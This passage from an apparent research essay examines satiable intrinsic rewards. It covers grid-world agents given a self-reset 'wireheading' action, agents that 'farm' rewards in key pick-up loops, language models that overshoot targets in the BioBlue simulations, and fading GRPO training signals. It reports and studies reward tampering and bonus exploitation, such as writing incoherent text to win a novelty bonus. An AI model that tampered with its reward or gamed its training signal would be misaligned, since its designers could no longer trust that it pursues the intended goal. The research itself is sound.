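Metoyer then gave some agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. Using it amounts to wireheading, or tampering with one's own reward signal instead of earning the reward as intended. The limit still applied, so resetting alone could earn at most 0.75, which a single reset at the start could achieve. Solving the task earned more. On 200 sampled layouts, the best routes Metoyer checked with the reset action used it once or twice, went on to reach the goal, and earned at least 1.46.

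The agents did not learn this. Metoyer trained them with PPO, a widely used actor-critic method, in four settings with 20 random seeds each. Agents without the reset action solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs, and agents with it in only 2 of 80. In the second task, agents without the reset action succeeded in all 20 runs, and agents with it in none of 20.

The agents' policies stayed almost uniform, meaning that they chose among the seven actions nearly at random. In two of the four settings they pressed the button less often than they would have by chance, so it would be misleading to say that they simply learned to press it. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. Their needs stayed low, and they collected at least 93% of the maximum intrinsic reward. They had almost nothing left to gain from that reward, but they kept wandering until time ran out.

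Metoyer's untested explanation is that random behaviour was already good enough. An agent that chooses uniformly among seven actions presses the reset about 91 times in 640 steps, so its needs hardly have time to grow. It collects nearly all the intrinsic reward without learning anything, and the frequent small rewards from resetting may obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. Most agents reached the goal by chance early in training but never learned to return to it.

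A small penalty for pressing the button solved the problem. The table shows the results for one of the four settings.

| Reward | Runs that solved the task, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 |
| Task and needs, no reset action | 20 |
| With free reset | 1 |
| With reset at a penalty of 0.01 | 3 |
| With reset at a penalty of 0.1 | 20 |
| With reset at a penalty of 1 | 20 |

Metoyer had predicted that a penalty of 0.1 would not be enough. In a simplified version of the task, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, so the penalty that worked was well above what should deter an ideal agent. The intrinsic reward helped when the agent couldn't satisfy it directly, but with a free reset it was worse than no intrinsic reward.

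### Repeated pick-ups and the effect of a limit

Even without the reset action, some agents whose needs grew quickly fell into a loop of picking up the key and dropping it, which Metoyer calls farming. No agent farmed when a need took 160 steps to grow from 0 to 1, but 4 of 20 did at 60 steps, 9 of 20 at 40, and 18 of 20 at 30. Farming was a bad strategy because it satisfied only the need to grasp, while the other two needs rose close to their maximum. At the fastest growth rate, agents that farmed averaged a discounted total of −0.94, while solving the task could earn at least 0.97 on every layout checked.

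In DoorKey, agents with the limited reward farmed only when the training program rescaled how much better or worse than expected each action had been, relative to the other actions in its batch. Without this rescaling, agents with an unlimited bonus for every pick-up or door change still farmed in all 20 runs, at about 297 pick-ups per episode. This is good evidence that a limit on reward can prevent endless repetition, at least under some training methods. However, agents with only the task reward never learned to solve the task when the rescaling was removed.

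Metoyer also compared the exploration need alone with an episodic novelty reward. Novelty agents solved the task in 17 of 20 runs. Agents with the exploration need solved it in 11 of 20 when the need grew slowly and in none when it grew four times as fast. Five new views in quick succession bring the need close to zero, and at the slow rate it then takes 64 steps to grow by 0.1. An agent in that state gets little reward for looking further, whereas a novelty agent gets a reward for every new view.

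The result of 0 out of 20 is harder to interpret. To make the rewards comparable for a randomly acting agent, Metoyer gave the fast-growing need six times the weight of the slow one. An agent that let this need rise to its maximum would lose about 5.5 points, while solving the task could earn at most 1, so the weighting may have harmed these agents more than satiation did. On a grid with four times the area, novelty agents again had the highest average success of the three groups, but the gap between 8 and 6 solved runs was small enough to be chance.

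These experiments tested a homeostatic reward, not learning progress. The needs grow back on their own, return to their starting level in every episode, and can be satisfied as well by a familiar action as by a new discovery, so mastery plays no part. For a learning-progress agent, the nearest equivalent of the reset would be an action that erased what it had learned. Such an action would increase the agent's total reward only if the reward did not subtract losses in learning. Metoyer did not test such an agent, or a novelty agent able to erase its memory, and used only one main configuration of PPO. The bonus for varied actions is a particular concern because a different setting might have produced less random policies.

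### A test that is still missing

No published experiment appears to have trained matched agents on learning progress and on novelty, frozen both, and moved them to a richer world. The *Mario* study froze a curious policy but used only prediction error, and Metoyer's test on a larger grid measured task success rather than the territory agents entered.

A suitable test would compare agents with the same network, training method and number of steps that differed only in their intrinsic reward. They would train in a finite world until the learning-progress reward had stayed near zero for some time. Every action would carry a small penalty, and every agent could choose to do nothing. Half the agents trained on each reward would see their recent progress or visit counts, and half would not. This would distinguish agents that had failed to learn when to stop from those that lacked the information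 to do so.

The researchers would then freeze the policies but let the prediction models keep learning, so that progress in the new world remained measurable. They could place each agent in four worlds:

| World | If the policy learned to follow progress | If the policy learned to seek novelty |
|---|---|---|
| The training world, fully mastered | Does nothing | Keeps touring |
| A larger world of mastered rooms | Soon stops | Visits every room |
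| A larger world with new skills to learn | Explores, then stops | Explores and keeps touring |
| A larger world of random static | Samples it, then stops | Keeps watching or moving |

To measure acquisitive pressure, researchers could put prices on doors, as in the locked-door example. Agents would need to encounter these prices during training, since a frozen policy can't learn what a new price means. Researchers could also record how many tools each agent gathered and how many it used.

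An agent that stands still may be lost rather than satisfied, as the night level in *Mario* shows. Each world should therefore contain a familiar object that every agent has learned to fetch for a task reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly requires, as part of its definition, that a model be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. The test would also need many runs. With 20 runs in each group, Metoyer's difference between 17 and 11 successes would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the rewards were equally good.

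The larger world of mastered rooms would provide the most informative comparison. If agents trained on learning progress stopped there while equally capable novelty agents accepted a penalty to enter room after room, the stopping point would have carried over from the reward to the policy. If both groups kept entering rooms despite the penalty, the researchers could repeat the training with a few rooms that looked new but contained nothing to learn, to find out whether the habit came from the reward or from the training worlds.

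## Tests of language models: stopping at enough and training signals that fade

Metoyer's grid-world agents had to learn from experience how to meet their needs. With a language model, researchers can describe a need in the prompt and see whether the model stops when it has enough.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) ran this kind of test on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. At each step the model received a few numbers, replied with an amount to consume or harvest, and was then told its reward. Each model played each of four simulations ten times, with 100 steps per run.

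| Simulation | Task | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| One need | Keep one internal level near its target despite random changes | Both mostly succeeded |
| Two needs | Keep two independent levels near their targets of 100 | Both often pushed one level far above its target |
| Two goods | Divide up to 10 units per step between two goods, each worth less the more the model already has | Both often put everything into one good |
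| Renewable food | Harvest potatoes without slowing their regrowth | GPT-4o mini took too little, Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |

Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no failure rates. They label one excerpt as the ninth sheet in a file of failed runs by GPT-4o mini with two needs, which suggests that at least nine of its ten runs went wrong, though they also count mild faults such as pointless oscillation as failures. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a forum post about the experiments, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta argue that averages would hide the failures because runs go wrong at different steps, and a run that hoards the first good cancels out one that hoards the second. That is a fair objection to averaging the levels, but counting failed runs would have avoided the problem.

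### Runs that began well

In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both needs near their targets for seven steps and then began to overfill the second, which was 287 above its target by step 28. From step 31 the model gave it 15 units, then 20, then 25, and kept raising the amount by 5 with only a few interruptions. At step 99 it supplied 325 units, and the level was 10,984 above the target. The model still regulated the first need quite well. When the first ran low, the model topped it up and gave the second nothing for a step. In another run, the model acted sensibly for 41 steps before it started to overfill the second need, which finished 227 above its target.

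Claude 3.5 Haiku overcorrected when balancing the two goods. After three steps it had 123 units of the first and 137 of the second, so it shifted its harvest towards the first, going from 5 and 5 to 6 and 4, 7 and 3, and then 8 and 2. This brought the totals to 149 and 151. The model should then have gone back to an even split, but it continued to 9 and 1 and then to 10 and 0, where it stayed. It finished with 1,076 units of the first good and 154 of the second. If the reward had grown with the logarithm of each total, for example, one more unit of the second good would have been worth seven times as much as one more of the first.

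Adding a sentence about the benefit of balance to the prompt improved the results, but some runs still failed. In one of these, GPT-4o mini moved from 5 of each good to 0 of one and 10 of the other within six steps, although the good it favoured was ahead from the start. Pihlakas and colleagues report that models usually do not recover from such a change.

### Why the models overshot

One explanation is that the models repeat patterns from their own earlier answers, because a language model learns to predict text and those answers are part of the text it is continuing. The amounts in these runs look like counting, by ones in the harvests and by fives in the overfilled need. Repetition also fits GPT-4o mini's behaviour with the potatoes. It kept cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 even when the food was growing back to its maximum of 20 after every harvest and it could have taken more.

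Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that models may fall back on unlimited maximisation because reinforcement learning treats more reward as better by default. The prompts may have encouraged this, since they told the models to "optimise for the best rewards". However, the models carried on even after the reward for an overfilled need became negative. A general habit of maximising is also hard to reconcile with GPT-4o mini's small potato harvests, or with both models' success at managing a single need.

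A third suggestion is that developers may combine goals in training by adding up separate scores with fixed weights, so that a large gain on one goal can make up for any loss on another. This might explain why a model would neglect one of the two goods, but not why it would overfill a need, which loses reward on that need without gaining any on the other. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also speculate that long, repetitive tasks shift a model's internal activity towards something like boredom or fatigue, but they did not measure that activity.

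In a later abstract of *BioBlue*, the researchers favour repetition as the explanation, but leave open why the runaway behaviour appeared only with several goals. Difficulty with waiting, which Pihlakas and Kuriakose mention in their February 2026 revision, may be part of the reason. When a level is too high, the right response is to consume nothing until it falls. Both models could do this with one need. With two needs, GPT-4o mini often fed the second when the first required nothing, as if it had to feed something at every step.

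*Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* (Pihlakas, 2025) proposes experiments that could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could delete the history and show the model only the current levels, which contain everything it needs to choose well. If the overshooting stopped, repetition would be the likely cause. If the model still added more to a level already 200 above its target, the cause would have to be something else. Researchers could also insert a runaway sequence into the history of a model that had behaved well, to see whether it continued the sequence.

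None of these experiments would reveal much about drives that come from training. The rewards in *BioBlue* were words in a conversation and did not change the model's weights. The simulations measure whether a model can keep to a limited goal it has just been given. A model may fail without having any lasting interest in consuming more, or pass despite having open-ended aims that the simulation doesn't bring out. Finding a trained drive requires comparing models with different training. The failures still matter in practice, because an agent that overshoots its target uses up resources whatever the cause.

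### When a solved problem stops teaching

A form of satiation does occur inside the training of language models. Developers often train reasoning models on problems with answers that a program can check, using a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model attempts each problem several times, and the program compares each attempt with the rest of its group. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and several universities, gives the formula:

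advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The table applies the formula to eight attempts at one problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Correct answers | Total reward | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Average size of advantage |
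|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 | None wrong | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 4 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | None correct | 0 | 0 |

With four successes, the program can compare correct answers with wrong ones, and it pushes the model strongly towards the correct ones. With eight, every answer earns the full reward, so each reward equals the average. The formula then divides zero by zero, which training programs treat as zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the gradient, the calculated change in the model's weights. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such a set of answers a "silent group".

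The training signal fades unevenly as a model approaches mastery. According to *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026), the advantage of correct answers shrinks towards zero as the success rate rises, while the few remaining failures get increasingly large negative advantages. With seven successes out of eight, training discourages the one wrong answer seven times as strongly as it reinforces each correct answer.

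Eight failed attempts at a problem also give no training signal, even though the model has not mastered the problem. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at many points in training and found that performance was lower when the model failed every attempt on a larger share of problems (correlation −0.86). This does not establish that the missing signal caused the lower performance, because a weaker model would fail more problems anyway.

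The chance of a silent group depends on p, the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives this chance for independent attempts. For groups of eight it is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

A group of eight attempts provides no training signal when every attempt earns the same reward. The chance of this is 0.8% for a problem the model solves half the time, 43% at a success rate of 90%, and 92% at 99%. Such groups are common in practice. In a training run on mathematics problems with groups of eight, *EP-GRPO* (2026) recorded no variation in reward at 58.8% of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. These figures combine problems the model had mastered with problems it could not solve, but *DAPO* reports that the number of fully solved problems kept growing in its own training.

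### A fading signal and a fading reward

The reward in GRPO never fades. The model gets a full point for its thousandth correct answer to the same problem, whereas a learning-progress reward would have fallen to zero long before. Only the training signal disappears, because GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rewards of its group. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces this comparison with a fixed advantage of +1 for every correct answer and −1 for every wrong one, so every group produces a training signal even though the rewards are unchanged.

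Even with this fixed scoring, training on a perfectly mastered problem doesn't push the model in any consistent direction, because the updates cancel on average. The same happens in an actor-critic agent whose actions are all equally unrewarding. In GRPO, the group average takes the place of the critic and removes most of the remaining random movement.

A group that produces no training signal does not weaken anything the model has already learned. A fading signal therefore limits how far training on one problem can strengthen a habit, but it does not train the model to drop the habit.

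A fading reward can teach a model a preference if the model chooses what to do next. A reward for correct answers favours problems the model has mastered, because it always gets them right. A learning-progress reward favours new problems, as with the skills behind the locked door, so it is more likely to produce a lasting drive to look for new things to learn. In ordinary reasoning training, the training program chooses the problems, so the model never practises this choice.

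When correctness no longer distinguishes the answers, other parts of the reward can also gain influence. Suppose all eight answers are correct, and four of them earn an extra 0.01 for an unusual style. The group average is 1.005 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the unusual answers get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1. The 0.01 bonus now trains the model as strongly as correctness did when half the model's answers were correct. The proposal to satiate AI preferences carries a similar risk, since whatever preference remains unsatisfied then determines what the AI does. Without a bonus, the only remaining influence in many versions of GRPO is a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model.

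### Choosing problems the model can still learn from

When a group of answers gives no training signal, developers usually replace the problem with another. The *DAPO* system generates 16 answers to each problem, throws out problems where the answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until it has a full batch. Adding this filter raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. The researchers added it last, after four other changes had raised the score from 30% to 42%, so the gain might be different without those changes.

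The filter requires extra computing. If 59% of groups give no training signal, a program has to generate about 2.4 groups for each one it keeps. *DAPO* argues that this need not slow training much, because most of the time is spent waiting for the longest answers. In its test, the filtered run reached the same performance sooner than the unfiltered one.

Filtering also keeps satiation on single problems from becoming satiation overall. When the model masters a problem, another takes its place, so every batch gives a full training signal as long as the list contains problems with mixed results. Goal sampling by learning progress has the same effect in robots. The *DAPO* list is finite, with about 17,000 problems, but those with mixed results may never run out. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* finds that the share of discarded problems levels off below 100%, because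 the model continues to solve some problems only part of the time.

Other programs try to predict which problems will be useful before spending any attempts on them. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) sorts problems into categories and favours those with the largest average advantage, ignoring its sign, as a stand-in for how much the model will learn. *Actor-Curator* (2026) derives the same measure for a single problem:

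expected size of advantage = 2√(p(1 − p))

It peaks at 1 when the model solves the problem half the time. It drops to 0.8 at success rates of 20% and 80%, and to 0.2 at 99%.

This score measures how mixed the results are now, not learning progress. A problem gets the highest score for as long as the model is stuck at 50% on it. If a faulty checker marked answers right or wrong at random, the program would rate the problem as ideal practice, which is the noisy TV problem again. Measuring actual improvement would identify both cases. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) includes learning progress among the ways to choose training questions, but notes that researchers can estimate it only in some settings.

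Very hard problems need more attempts. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all the attempts in a group of eight will fail in 66% of cases, leaving no training signal. With 64 attempts, this happens in under 4% of cases. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods, describes a system called DARS that accordingly spends more computing on problems the model usually fails.

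*Manifold Bandits* (2026) points out that a program that chooses problems only by difficulty has no direct control over the variety of problem types. If most of the half-solved problems were in geometry, the model would mostly practise geometry. At best, this mildly restrains acquisitive pressure, because the program narrows the range of skills by accident and a designer could easily widen it again.

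### Novelty bonuses for reasoning

Filtering cannot help a model that gives nearly the same answer every time, a common problem in this kind of training. Some researchers therefore add a curiosity bonus for unusual reasoning. *CDE* (2025) bases its bonus on how low a probability the model assigns to its own answer and on how much several estimates of the answer's value disagree. It proves that, in a simplified linear setting, the disagreement bonus is equivalent to a classical count bonus and so would fade with familiarity in the same way.

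Yang and colleagues warn that a model can exploit a bonus for improbable words by writing incoherent text. *Count Counts* (2025) instead uses pseudo-counts for whole chains of reasoning. It excludes any code the model writes while solving mathematics problems without tools, because that code would add noise to the bonus.

A bonus at every step also risks making answers longer, because it rewards the model for adding steps. *Count Counts* adds up the uncertainty of all the steps and then takes the square root. If an answer has 100 steps, each with an independent uncertainty of 1, separate bonuses add up to 100, but the combined bonus is only 10. The method also limits the bonus and scales it down before adding it to the advantage for correctness, because too much bonus could lead the model to explore aimlessly.

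Some designs reduce exploration as the model improves, including two described in the survey by Yang and colleagues. One, i-MENTOR, gives its curiosity bonus only to incorrect answers, so a problem stops earning the bonus once the model always solves it. The other, DACE, penalises confidence on hard problems and rewards it on easy ones. Both are closer than a plain novelty bonus to a reward that ends with mastery, but neither measures learning progress.

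Yang and colleagues found no work that compared these bonuses on a shared benchmark, so it is hard to tell how much any of them helps, and there is no good basis for ranking them.

No one appears to have published a test of whether such a bonus changes what the finished model seeks. Researchers have concentrated on whether the bonuses help models solve more problems. The bonuses described here reward unusual ways of answering assigned problems, so their most likely lasting effect is more varied or more long-winded answers. A drive to seek novelty seems more likely to come from training agents that can choose their own tasks, tools and places to search.

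Researchers could check this by adapting the test of matched, frozen agents to two copies of a language model, only one of them trained with a novelty bonus. Instead of choosing among rooms, each copy would choose among mastered problems, learnable problems and meaningless text, or end the session. If the copy trained with the bonus accepted more penalties than the other copy to see unfamiliar material, it would have kept a preference for novelty after the bonus was removed.
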